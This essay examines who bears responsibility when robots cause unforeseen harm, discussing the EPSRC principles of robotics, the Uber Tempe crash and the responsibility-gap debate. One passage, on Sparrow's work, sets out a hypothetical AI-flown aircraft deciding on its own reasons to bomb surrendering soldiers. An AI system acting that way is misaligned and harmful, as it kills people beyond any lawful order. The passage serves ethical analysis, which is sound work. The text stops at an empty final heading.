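# The designer's responsibility for a robot's behaviour and the limits of anticipating changing environments

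## What the principle says and what it means to be responsible

Robots in factories, hospitals, homes and streets sometimes behave in ways their builders did not expect. When a robot causes harm, people must decide who is morally and legally responsible. The usual candidates are the designer (the people and the firm that decide how to build and train the robot and where it may work), the operator (who runs or supervises it in service), and the owner or user. Responsibility is hardest to assign when the designer had not anticipated the circumstances in which the harm occurred.

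*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was crossing an avenue outside a crosswalk, and the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (NTSB, 2019; quoted in Fortune, 2019). The software did not class her as a bicycle moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely. Tempe police found that the human operator was watching a television show (KPBS, 2019).

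Some years earlier, a group of British academics and practitioners had written a short, general answer to the question of who is responsible in such cases, but parts of it are less clear than they look.

### Five rules for the people who make and use robots

The group grew out of a discussion in November 2009 at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of research in the UK. Alan Winfield said there that researchers in intelligent robotics could no longer treat their work as ethically neutral, or as "someone else's ethical problem", and he later printed his statement in *The Ethical Roboticist* (2010). The EPSRC and its sister council for the arts and humanities, the AHRC, then convened a retreat in September 2010 at a hotel in the New Forest. Winfield wrote *Can robots be Three Laws safe?* (2010) from the retreat, where about 25 people from robotics,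 law, psychology, philosophy and the arts had drafted five "laws" for designers and operators.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who took part, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the funders feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The participants, she says, introduced the claim that robots are not responsible parties under the law. They had all seen people grow confused about what robots are, and thought that companies and governments could exploit the confusion by presenting a robot as the responsible party. The claim was therefore originally a response to manufacturers or operators who blame the machine. Whether it also answers a designer who says nobody could have known is a separate question.

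The group drafting rules for robots in 2010 had to deal with Isaac Asimov's laws, from his stories of the 1940s: a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm, must obey human orders unless that breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless that breaks the other two. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) gives the group's reasons for rejecting these laws as a model. Asimov invented them as fictional devices, and his own plots depend on their loopholes. They would also fail in practice, because a robot cannot know all the ways a person might come to harm, and even people get confused about what an order means. Above all, the subjects of any law must be the humans who design and use robots, not the robots. This last reason is the strongest, because it does not depend on how clever robots become. But if a robot cannot know every way somebody might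 get hurt, its designer probably cannot either, and the group was about to move the duty to prevent harm from the robot to the designer.

The lawyer Lilian Edwards wrote the first three rules on the back of an envelope and credited Winfield with the idea that the laws should be for roboticists (*Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists*, 2010). A small group that included Winfield and Bryson added two more. Under the five rules, designers should not make robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except for national security; designers and operators should keep robots within the law; robots are products whose design process should assure their safety and security; nobody should design robots to deceive vulnerable users; and it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. When the rules came out in May 2011, Winfield called the wording "a negotiated compromise"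 (*Revisiting Asimov*, 2011), and Bryson knew of no author who was entirely happy with it.

The EPSRC put the rules on its website in 2011. Five years later, the UK's main learned society for AI research held a workshop to review them. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, report that its members voted on fourteen amendments, additions or reflections and agreed unanimously that the rules needed amending "through a thorough and inclusive process". Boden and colleagues nevertheless kept the 2011 wording, apart from minor corrections, in the text they published in a journal in 2017.

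In April 2016 the British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 8611, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a guide to the ethical design of robots. It repeats the rules' central sentence almost word for word: "humans, not robots, are the responsible agents" (quoted in Robotics and Automation News, 2017). Bryson (2016) gives much of the credit for this to Winfield, who belonged to both drafting groups. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a trade press account, explains that the standard offers only guidance and that a firm cannot claim to comply with it. The standard's foreword acknowledges that the technology was changing fast and that the drafters had left some areas out, though they had tried to anticipate future circumstances. A new edition replaced it in March 2023. When BSI proposed the revision, it explained that new types of robot had emerged and brought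 new hazards.

### Rule 2 and its commentary

The second of the five rules covers responsibility, and Boden and colleagues give it in two versions. The "semi-legal" version begins, "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." Under it, people should design and operate robots "as far as is practicable" to comply with existing laws and with fundamental rights and freedoms, including privacy. The version for a general audience reads, "Robots should be designed and operated to comply with existing law, including privacy." It omits the sentence about responsible agents and the phrase "as far as is practicable", which is the only phrase in the rule that limits what people must do.

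Edwards's draft began instead with "Humans are responsible for the actions of robots." This claims more than the published sentence, which says that only humans are responsible agents, meaning that only they can owe duties, answer for their acts, and fairly be blamed or held liable. The draft claimed that some human is in fact responsible for whatever a robot does. One can accept the published sentence and still hold that robots occasionally do harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

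In its commentary on the rule, the group asserts that people can make sure robots act within human laws. It accepts that nobody sets out to build a robot that breaks the law, but says designers are not lawyers and need reminding that doing a task as well as possible may conflict with somebody's rights. Its example is a robot that looks after a vulnerable person and sends data about them to a hospital day and night. This may be good medicine, but it must be weighed against the person's privacy and their right to refuse treatment. Designers should build in ways to respect such limits, such as an off-switch.

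In the passage on responsibility, the group then describes robots as "just tools" that serve goals humans specify. In the introduction, it calls them "very special tools" but does not say how much the specialness matters. The people who buy and use a robot have duties, as do those who design and build it. "Sometimes it is up to designers to think ahead", the group continues, because robots may be able to learn and adapt their behaviour. This is all it says about anticipation. It does not say when designers should think ahead or how far ahead is enough. The only reason it gives is that the robot may change, and it does not mention that the robot's surroundings may change too.

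The commentary then adds, "But users may also make robots do things their designers did not foresee." If the user is a child, the parent who bought the robot has the job of supervising. The commentary therefore divides responsibility among several people according to what each can see and control, but it offers no method for dividing it in a given case.

It closes with the strong claim that if a robot's actions turn out to break the law, that will "always be the responsibility, legal and moral, of one or more human beings". This restores what was in the draft but left out of the rule itself. The claim covers only actions that break the law, and a robot can hurt someone without breaking the law. But most of that limit disappears in the commentary on rule 5, where if a robot malfunctions and causes damage, "a human will be to blame".

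The plain version of Rule 5 says that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for a robot. The semi-legal version calls for the attribution of "the person with legal responsibility for a robot". The group thought robots should be treated like cars, since the UK keeps a register of who is responsible for each vehicle but none for dogs and cats. Robots could have a similar public register, or each could have a searchable online licence naming its maker and the person who acquired it. Bryson gives the example of a car that has smashed into your house. Even if the car is empty, you can find its owner from the number plate, and you should be able to do the same for a robot embedded in your wall.

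A register gives an injured person somewhere to start, as the group claimed. It does not establish who was at fault, and the group accepted that a designer and a user might share liability where a design problem combined with the user's own modifications. In the Tempe crash, the car's owner was known, but several parties were candidates for blame. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* lists lapses by the operator, lax governance at the company, and thin public oversight by the state.

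### What it means to be responsible

"Responsible" does several jobs in these few lines. Imagine a robot that carries medicines along hospital corridors and one day knocks a patient down.

*Moral responsibility* means deserving blame or owing an explanation. An engineer who knew that the brakes were weak and kept quiet deserves blame for the patient's fall, whatever a court decides. *Legal responsibility* is whatever the law imposes on a person or firm, such as a duty, a penalty or a bill. The hospital may have to compensate the patient even if nobody on its staff did anything shameful. The two often go together, but a statute can create only legal responsibility. When the group wrote "legal and moral", it therefore made two claims, and the legal one is much easier to make true.

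Responsibility can also be forward-looking or backward-looking. *Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to do something in advance, as when a designer ought to find out whether patients use those corridors on crutches before the robot starts work. *Backward-looking responsibility* is answering for harm that has already happened, as when the firm explains the fall, takes the blame or pays compensation. "Think ahead" refers to the first and "always the responsibility of one or more human beings" to the second, and the commentary moves from one to the other within a few sentences. This is usually harmless, since people are ordinarily blamed for harm because they neglected a duty beforehand. It becomes a problem when the designer thought ahead as well as anyone could and the patient still fell. Then either some other human was at fault, or a human is responsible in a sense that doesn't require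 fault, or the commentary is wrong.

That case is hard because of the *control condition*, the claim that a person is responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise. If a supplier secretly fitted a defective brake that no inspection would have revealed, the engineer does not meet the condition and, on this view, is not to blame. Taken literally, the condition would let people escape blame by not looking for problems, so lawyers ask what was *foreseeable*: what a competent designer could reasonably have expected at the time, whether or not this designer did. Wet floors in a hospital are foreseeable even if the designer never thought about them. By the same test, anyone who builds a car can foresee that people will cross the road away from the crosswalk, so the fact that the design did not consider this does not excuse the Tempe accident.

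In a post of October 2010, Edwards asked whether a manufacturer is liable in negligence (that is, for failing to take reasonable care) if it could not "reasonably foresee" what its robots might do "after a few months in the wild". A reader replied with a harder case, a robot working in a situation that nobody could reasonably have predicted, where it seems unfair to put the burden on any individual or perhaps even on a company. Edwards thought that existing law on negligence, product liability and liability for animals provided adequate models for robots, though the results might need "tweaking".

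### Two kinds of ignorance

Her phrase "in the wild" covers two things a designer may not know: how the robot will behave and what its *operating environment* will contain. The operating environment is the places, people, objects, rules and weather among which the robot works. For the hospital robot, it includes corridors, trolleys, visitors and the wet floor, and next year perhaps a new wing with glass doors.

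A robot's behaviour can be hard to anticipate because the robot learns or because its surroundings are unpredictable, and either can happen without the other. A robot that keeps learning may surprise its designer even in a sealed laboratory where nothing else changes. A robot that never learns may still drive into a glass door because no one expected glass doors, even if its designer could work out its response to any given input. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* treats the two separately. It states that many robots work in surroundings that are unpredictable to some degree, which by itself calls for a different approach to safety, and that the ways robots can learn present "further assurance challenges".

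The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a robot learns, its designer can limit the learning, switch it off before sale, or keep track of it. BS 8611 takes the last approach. Two robots that were identical when they left the factory may learn different things and come to pose different risks, so the standard recommends that designers and operators be able to identify such changes in each machine. None of these measures would alert a designer to the glass doors. Replying to a reader in 2011, Winfield agreed that more autonomous robots may do things their designers did not anticipate. He concluded that the designer "must go to great lengths to assure the safety of the robot", by good design, compliance with standards, and rigorous testing, which engineers know how to do "reasonably well". This is a fair answer to the first kind of ignorance but a weaker one to the second, because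 a test can only include situations that somebody thought of.

In practice, uncertainty about the robot and uncertainty about its environment overlap, because a robot that learns from its surroundings behaves in ways that depend on what those surroundings contain. The group had learning robots in mind when it wrote about thinking ahead, but changing environments make that duty harder to meet than learning does.

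There are four main views on who is responsible for what a robot does beyond the limits of that duty. The first, which is closest to the 2010 rules, holds that humans are always responsible, because a robot is a tool that someone chose to make and use. The second holds that robots whose behaviour no one can predict sometimes create a responsibility gap, in which a robot does harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. The third sets blame aside and would make the maker pay even for harm it could not have foreseen, an approach known as strict liability. The fourth spreads responsibility over users, operators and institutions as well as designers. This fits Boddington's (2016) remark in *EPSRC principles of robotics* that responsibility is "a multifaceted notion" at work within nested systems of people who answer to one another.

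## The view that humans always answer for what robots do

The first view, that some human is always responsible, is close to common sense. Porter (2021), in a doctoral thesis at the University of York, calls this the "Standard View" and argues that unforeseen harms create a problem for it. The 2010 rules assert the view without arguing for it. The arguments for it come mainly from Deborah Johnson, who works on the ethics of computing, and Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who wrote a commentary on rule 2.

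### The tether between artefacts and people

In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Miller (2008) replied to the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had argued that a computer system could count as a moral agent without free will or mental states. As Sharkey (2017) summarises their reply in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, computational artefacts are "human-tethered" because what they do always depends on the people who designed and developed them. Someone who opens a door for a person carrying a package does a small good deed. An automatic door is just as useful, but nobody praises it. By the same reasoning, nobody should blame the door if it shuts on the person's arm. If anyone deserves blame, it is whoever chose the sensor, set the timing or neglected the maintenance.

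A door is an easy case because it does the same thing every day. Two years earlier, Johnson had considered harder cases in *Computer systems*. In one, soldiers lay a landmine during a battle, and many years later a child steps on it and dies. Neither the soldiers nor the designer meant to kill that child, but Johnson refuses to treat the explosion as a natural event, because human intentions explain why the mine was in that field and why it went off. The example also bears on changing environments, though Johnson does not use it that way. The mine stayed the same while the battlefield became a place where children play.

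Her other case is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm, a piece of malicious code, in each. The program learns which technique works best on each kind of machine, so eventually neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson says this "makes no difference", because somebody programmed it to learn that way, and people who release something they do not fully understand are "engaging in risky behavior".

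Both examples rather favour her view. Landmines and worms are made to do harm, so it is easy to blame the people behind them whatever the details. It is harder to blame the designer of the hospital's medicine robot, which is meant to help, because the designer may have taken every known precaution.

Sharkey extends the argument to robots whose behaviour nobody programmed line by line. Engineers can train a robot on examples, or "evolve" it by trying many variants and keeping those that score best on a measure of fitness, but somebody still chose the training or the measure. If the robot then makes unpredictable decisions, somebody also chose to let it make them. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, likewise conclude that a designer keeps "strong moral responsibility" even for an agent that can learn and alter its own programming.

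### Why the robot cannot take the blame

Even if a robot's behaviour can be traced back to people, the robot could still share the blame. To rule this out, Johnson and Sharkey need a separate argument that robots are not the kind of thing that can be responsible.

Johnson starts from the standard philosophical account of action, which sets five conditions. An agent must have mental states, including an intention to act. The agent must behave outwardly in some way, the mental states must cause this behaviour, the behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone it can help or harm. Johnson thinks computers can meet all of these conditions except the first. A program can turn off a life-support machine, and its internal states can cause it to do so, but it has no intention that arises from freedom. Johnson therefore concludes that computers are not *moral agents* but are still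 *moral entities*, because, unlike rocks, they have purposes that people built into them, and those purposes make a moral difference. When something goes wrong, Johnson thinks we should evaluate the designer, the artefact and the user together.

Johnson's argument is weakest on freedom. She admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious and that we cannot know whether an unpredictable machine is free in the same way. This is a good reason not to assume that robots are agents, but it does not prove her stronger claim that they never can be.

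Sharkey argues from biology instead. She draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the chemistry of attachment in mammals. Hormones such as oxytocin extend an animal's concern for its own safety to its close kin. Humans and other mammals then learn social practices, and feel pain when others exclude or disapprove of them. Some animals seem to have a sense of fairness. Capuchin monkeys working for treats refused to go on when they saw another monkey get a better treat for the same work. Robots lack this biology. A robot doesn't suffer if someone removes one of its wheels, so it has no concern for itself that could grow into concern for others. Engineers could program it to behave as if it cared, but that would be one more human intervention.

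This explains how morality arose in mammals, but not why it couldn't arise another way, and Sharkey accepts that it is hard to rule out a future robot that is trained or raised to be moral. In 2017 she also pointed out that there was no convincing example of a robot with a general grasp of right and wrong. That second reason is weaker now that language models can discuss moral problems fluently, but their fluency doesn't weaken the first, which concerns what a machine cares about rather than how well it performs.

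### What the argument proves

Put together, the case for the principle runs roughly like this:

1. Every robot exists because people built it, and works where it does because people put it there or let it go there.
2. If the robot learns, people chose how it would learn and chose to let it act on what it learned.
3. A robot is not a responsible agent, so it cannot take responsibility over from those people.
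4. People who release a robot whose behaviour they cannot fully predict are knowingly taking a risk.
5. People who knowingly take a risk are responsible for any harm that comes of it.
6. Therefore, whenever a robot does harm, one or more humans are responsible.

The first two premises are very hard to deny, and they show that some human decision lies behind every deployment. This is enough to answer a firm that only blames the machine. But people are often not to blame for harm that their decisions led to. Hooker (2018) observes in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that we do not prosecute parents whose children go astray later in life, even if the parenting was flawed. One natural explanation is that children grow into agents who can answer for themselves. According to premise 3, robots never do, so anyone who doubts that premise has reason to doubt the conclusion.

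Premise 5 is the more serious problem. Johnson's own statement of the standard account says that individuals are not held responsible for consequences they could not foresee. To reconcile this with her verdict on the learning program, she would have to say that its designer could foresee some kind of harm, if not this particular one. That argument works for the landmine, because its designer can foresee that the war will end and people will return to their fields, but it works much less well for the hospital robot. Anyone who sells a machine can foresee that it will one day do something unexpected. If that were enough, every harm would count as foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer distinguish careful designers from careless ones.

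Premise 5 is more plausible if it covers only people who took a risk they should not have taken or failed to take reasonable precautions. But then "whenever" no longer belongs in the conclusion, because the premise doesn't cover harm from reasonable risks that were carefully managed, which is where people disagree about the principle.

### Who answers, and for how much

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, offers a more cautious version of this view in reply to Andreas Matthias's claim that learning machines create a responsibility gap. She now says that the responsibility at issue is accountability, which Mark Bovens defines as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another. The other party can ask questions and pass judgement, and consequences may follow. A hospital and its supplier can owe a patient an explanation even for a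 fall that neither could have prevented. In this sense, humans can always answer for what robots do if other people insist on it.

Johnson allows that a responsibility gap could open, but only through human choices, not because the technology is complex. In her view, deciding to use machines that nobody fully understands or controls does not commit anyone to accepting that nobody answers for them. She thinks there are good reasons to keep humans responsible, above all that doing so keeps developers under pressure to make their machines safe and reliable.

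This changes the principle from a statement of fact into a policy. It may well be a good policy, but the tether argument does not establish it. Its supporters have to defend it by its effects and its fairness to the people it holds responsible. Hooker goes further and considers it a "nonproblem" whether the machine or the designer is responsible, because people really want an incentive for good behaviour, and the law can supply one without settling who deserves blame. However, the law still has to apply that incentive to somebody, who may reasonably ask for a justification.

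A robot has tethers to many people, so the tether argument does not settle who should answer for what it does. After an accident, Johnson would ask whether the design was adequate, whether the parts met their specifications, whether the instructions were clear, and whether the users followed them. Each party answers for its own contribution. These questions are sensible, but they do not determine how much responsibility each party bears.

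Johnson and Noorman, in *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents*, a short paper of 2014, try to arrange matters in advance so that somebody can answer. They take it as their starting point that humans are and always should be held responsible for machines, even machines that learn. They then propose four principles for developers and everyone else who influences development:

- People should understand an artificial agent as a *sociotechnical system*, which means the device together with the people and social practices that make it work.
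- They should deal with questions of responsibility while the technology is still at an early stage.
- They should always put claims about what an agent can do in a particular context.
- They should think in terms of *responsibility practices*, such as training, orders, professional codes and penalties, through which people learn what others expect of them.

A longer version, Johnson and Noorman's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2014), applies the first principle to a robot that navigates a hospital on its own to deliver remote care. The engineers must test it, the hospital must train the staff who run and maintain it, and whoever buys it must check that it will not conflict with the hospital's procedures. The third principle matters when conditions are unusual. As Johnson and Noorman point out, a drone may be "autonomous" only in the sense that it can take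 off, navigate and land under normal conditions. Someone still has to watch it when conditions are irregular, and using the word loosely can obscure that need.

The second principle is closest to the group's remark about thinking ahead. Early design decisions can make it harder or easier to assign responsibility later. For example, a recorder built into a driverless car helps establish who did what before a crash. But Johnson and Noorman concede that early on nobody is sure what a technology will look like or how people will use it. Designers therefore have the most freedom to act when they know least about where their robot will work.

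### Objections to the wording of the rule

Sharkey agrees with rule 2 but complains that it gives no reasons and no guidance on where and when to use robots. Her arguments from the tether and from biology partly supply these reasons. She also doubts that complying with existing law is enough, because legislators did not have robots in mind. Britain's Human Rights Act, for instance, does not explicitly protect an older person from being left almost entirely in the care of robots, so a designer who considered only existing law would miss this risk.

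Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, objects that the rules run legal obligations and ethical demands together. Readers may therefore think that legal requirements are optional, and the group lost the chance to ask for more than the law does. He is especially puzzled by "as far as is practicable", since nobody can normally plead that they obeyed the law as far as they could. The phrase could be read as admitting that no designer can guarantee everything a robot will do, but that limits how much care to take, and the group applied it to the duty to obey the law. The distinction also matters for anticipation, because designers need to know whether thinking ahead is a legal duty, with penalties for neglecting it, or something good engineers do anyway.

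Müller agrees that humans remain ethically responsible even when robots are autonomous. But he questions rule 5's reference to "the person" responsible for a robot, because the user, the seller and the manufacturer can all be responsible at the same time, and the manufacturer will usually be a company.

Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, disputes the description of robots that underlies the rule. In his view, the group turned a fair statement about most current robots into a claim about what robots must always be. A companion robot might be both a tool and something a person bonds with emotionally, and future robots might have real psychological capacities. He suggests that robots are "liminal", neither living like an animal nor simply mechanical.

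Even if Prescott is right, designers would not necessarily be less responsible. A dog is not a tool and certainly has feelings, but its owner can still answer for a bite. Prescott's other point bears more directly on the designer's duty. The group assumed that people will see an honestly designed robot as a tool. But people saw living characters in a 1944 animation of moving geometric shapes, and owners felt a strong urge to care for the Tamagotchi, a very simple digital pet. Users may therefore treat a robot as a companion even when it is obviously a machine. Designers can foresee this, so they have more to anticipate than the group supposed.

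### Robots as moral agents and as legal persons

A more direct challenge is that some robots could themselves be responsible agents. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, sets three conditions. The robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. People must be unable to explain its behaviour without ascribing to it some disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. And its behaviour must show an understanding of responsibility to some other moral agent. Sullins argues that a robot meeting all three conditions would have moral rights and responsibilities, whether or not it was a person.

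His critics mostly attack the first condition. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that a robot could have every capacity that moral agency usually requires and still lack autonomy because of its history as an engineered product. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, similarly argues that machines are not responsible because their designers fixed the beliefs and desires behind their choices. These are newer forms of the tether argument. Humans do not choose their genes or their upbringing either, so the critics have to show why deliberate design undermines autonomy when ordinary upbringing does not. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* raises the more practical doubt that it is hard even to understand what holding a robot responsible would mean.

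This dispute matters less for the designer's responsibility than one might expect. If a robot did meet Sullins's conditions, it would become another candidate for blame, but the people who built and released it would not automatically be excused. Adults who act together can all be responsible for the result.

In a draft report of May 2016, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", with duties that included paying for damage they caused. This did not require any view about robot minds, since companies are legal persons too. But a robot has no money unless someone gives it a fund or an insurance policy, and if that is too small, an injured person may be unable to recover the rest from the people behind the robot. A similar problem arose in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York case of 1966, in which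 a man injured by a taxi struggled to reach the owner's other assets because the owner had divided his cabs among several companies with minimal insurance. In February 2017 the full Parliament asked the European Commission to consider electronic personhood in the long run. The Commission never proposed it, and in October 2020 the Parliament declared that AI systems did not need legal personality.

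### Keeping robots out of some roles

Sharkey concludes that if robots are not responsible agents and cannot judge social situations, people should not give them roles that require such judgement. A robot teacher would have to decide when to punish or restrain a child, and a robot carer when to stop an older person from doing something risky and whom to tell about it. Sharkey builds on Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, who argued in 2013 that robots should not make lethal decisions in battle because they lack judgement, common sense and an understanding of people's intentions. As she reads him, situations in battle vary too unpredictably for rules written beforehand. She thinks the same reasoning applies to any decision in which a robot might restrict people's freedom.

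Unlike rule 2, this lets designers ask what kind of judgement a robot's job calls for without listing every situation the robot might meet. A robot that brings meals to a care home needs little judgement, but one that decides whether a confused resident may go out alone needs a great deal, however many situations its designers list in advance.

If robots would do some of these jobs better than people, following the advice would mean those jobs are done less well. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robot soldiers could behave more ethically than human ones because they would not act out of revenge. Sharkey replies that humans can reflect on their mistakes and develop a better moral understanding, and that robots cannot. It is also unclear which roles the advice excludes. A driverless car that judges whether somebody at the kerb means to cross is judging a social situation, so a strict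 reading of her advice would keep it off the road. Her examples suggest a narrower reading, that robots should not decide what people may do or what happens to them. This would allow the car and the medicine robot, but it would not help their designers with surprises that involve no moral judgement, such as a new glass door across a hospital corridor.

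## The view that unpredictable robots leave no one to blame

Under the 2010 rules, some human must answer for any unlawful harm a robot does. But Matthias (2004), a programmer who became a philosopher, had already argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn will sometimes do harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. He thinks it unrealistic to expect society to stop using these machines. If it continues to use them, it must find some way to deal with this responsibility gap in morals and law.

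### The missing manual

Matthias argues that operating manuals allow people to meet the control condition with ordinary machines. A manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, so operators take over control and responsibility from the manufacturer when they switch the machine on. If it then does something the manual doesn't describe, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. People who burn their house down with a normal candle are themselves to blame, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

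Nobody can write a complete manual for a learning machine. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every instruction and can later find and correct a faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights spread across the network, so its builders can only infer what it has learned by testing how it responds. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a machine learns by trial and error, can continue after the machine starts work. Earlier tests then go out of date, and mistakes no longer show that the machine was badly built, because it has to make some to improve.

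Matthias argues that machines need to keep learning while in use because their environments keep changing. He imagines sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey office tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle lifts should learn to wait there, and afterwards they should unlearn it. The designer of such a system transfers part of the control over it to its operating environment, and usually cannot predict how that environment will influence it.

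The argument is that the people who make and use a learning robot cannot predict what it will do. Without a prediction they cannot choose a suitable course of action, so they do not control the robot. Because people are not responsible for what they do not control, the makers and users are not responsible for the robot's behaviour. Nobody else can take the responsibility, so no one is responsible.

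He gives four examples. One of the lifts strands an executive for half an hour, and the missed meeting causes a large financial loss. A Mars rover that has learned from video images which ground is easy to cross drives into a hole. A program that checks biopsy images for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist diagnoses healthy people as ill. An improved version of AIBO, the robot dog that Sony launched in 1999, learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child.

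### Weapons that choose their own targets

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, flown by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has reasons for doing so, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers the programmers, the officer who ordered the mission and the machine, and finds that none of them can satisfactorily be held responsible. He says that the officer would sometimes have to answer for actions they had no control over, and that nobody can punish a machine. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes this passage as the classic statement of the argument.

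He concludes that armies should not use such weapons. A just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the people killed in it, because killing enemies without such accountability treats them like vermin. Wars do include accidents for which nobody can justly be held responsible, but he regards these as regrettable exceptions. A weapon that typically caused them would be unethical. Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility.

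Sparrow's case for excusing the programmers is weaker than it looks. He compares them to parents whose children have left home, yet he thinks even very advanced machines would probably fall in a "grey area" short of full moral agency. The comparison also hardly applies to a hospital's medicine robot, which has no aims of its own.

### What designers can predict and control

Matthias is right that nobody can predict everything a learning robot will do. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, agree, because good test results cannot guarantee good behaviour in situations the tests left out. But designers rarely need to predict exact behaviour. Without knowing when the robot dog will start to gallop, its maker can easily predict that a robot which changes its gait to save power will sometimes move faster, and that some homes have small children.

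Matthias rejects the reply that makers can at least predict behaviour statistically, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will. This standard is too strict. A drug company cannot say which patient will react badly, but if it knows how often patients do, it can decide whether the drug is safe enough and what to tell doctors. It can therefore be blamed if it decides badly.

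Control also does not require prediction. Dog owners use a lead because they cannot predict what their dog will chase. Similarly, Sony could cap the robot dog's speed without knowing what gait it would learn. The cancer program is also an odd example of a lack of control. Its designers knew it would make mistakes and deliberately tilted it towards false alarms, because a missed cancer is worse. They controlled what mattered most, which was the kind of mistake it favoured. If nobody is to blame for a false alarm, that is because the designers' choice was reasonable, not because they lacked control.

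Matthias first discusses a rover that cannot learn and that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm obscures the view, and the rover falls into a hole. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. By his own account, then, people already accepted some losses that were nobody's fault before learning machines existed. Learning machines might make such losses much more common, or impose them on people who never agreed to the risk, but he would need to show this separately.

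### Parents, pet owners and employers

Marino and Tamburrini mainly object to the claim that people are never responsible for what they do not control. They accept it as a usual premise in arguments about moral responsibility, but they think Matthias stretches it too far by applying it to every fair ascription of responsibility, including legal ones. Courts have long dealt with damage where the chain of causes is unclear and nobody is obviously to blame. They hold parents responsible for what their children do, pet owners for their animals, and factory owners for damage their workers cause. A producer's expected profit can also be a good enough reason to hold the producer responsible, on the old principle that whoever takes the benefits should bear the burdens. In such cases, people ask which kinds of damage society can tolerate and who should compensate the victims, rather than starting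 with who was in control.

The factory owner is a better comparison than the parent. Marino and Tamburrini describe parents as responsible when they have failed to educate, care for or supervise a child properly, which is a fault. An employer who chose and trained a worker carefully may still have to pay for the worker's mistake. But this is a responsibility to pay, and Matthias had already mentioned taxes and insurance as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. To some extent, the two sides agree about who should pay but disagree about whether to call that responsibility.

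The reply therefore answers the legal question, because a legislature can use strict liability to make the firm pay. It leaves the moral question open, since Marino and Tamburrini say that any gap concerns only moral responsibility. The 2010 group claimed that humans are always responsible both legally and morally.

### Blaming the decision to release

A designer who has no control over a robot when it does harm may have had plenty earlier. Drunk drivers may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame them, because they chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this *tracing*, because it traces responsibility back to an earlier decision that the person controlled. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker of the lifts might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but it is the main point for designers, because their work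 is to build robots and release them.

Suppose the engineers who make the robot dog see it gallop in the laboratory and know that families with toddlers will buy it. A speed limit would cost little to add, but it would shorten the battery life that the firm advertises, so the firm sells the dog without one, and it injures a child. The engineers are to blame for releasing the dog as it was, even though they could not have known that it would hit this child on this day. They knew about the galloping and the toddlers, and they had a safer alternative, since a speed limit is meant to prevent this sort of injury. They would still be to blame if they had never seen the dog gallop, provided that a competent team would have checked.

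Suppose the hospital's medicine robot has a flashing lamp and learns which rhythm gets people to move aside soonest. Its designers know that rapid flashing can trigger seizures in some people with epilepsy, so they restrict the lamp to slow rhythms that doctors consider safe. Two years later, the hospital starts using a new drug that makes a few patients sensitive even to slow flashing. The drug's trials did not reveal this because nobody had any reason to test for it. The robot passes a ward, and a patient has a seizure and falls.

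Tracing the fall back to its causes does not help here, because it leads to designers who dealt with the risk they knew about, a hospital that bought an approved drug, and a drug company that tested it properly. Each of their decisions contributed, but none was careless. The only remaining complaint against the designers is that they knew something unexpected might happen one day, which is true of anyone who makes anything.

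Learning plays hardly any part in this accident, since a lamp with one fixed rhythm could have had the same effect. The surprise came from a change on the ward. Once doctors have reported the seizure, the designers know about the risk, and if they leave the lamps flashing, they are to blame for the next one. This kind of gap in responsibility therefore covers only the first accident, or the first few. But where a robot's surroundings keep changing, new kinds of accident will occur.

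*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes another proposal, which Champagne and Tonkens made for automated warfare. People would accept responsibility for harm before it happens, even if they would not meet the usual conditions for blame afterwards. Such a promise can create a duty to explain or to pay, but it does not make people deserve blame if they were careful.

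### Pressing the start button

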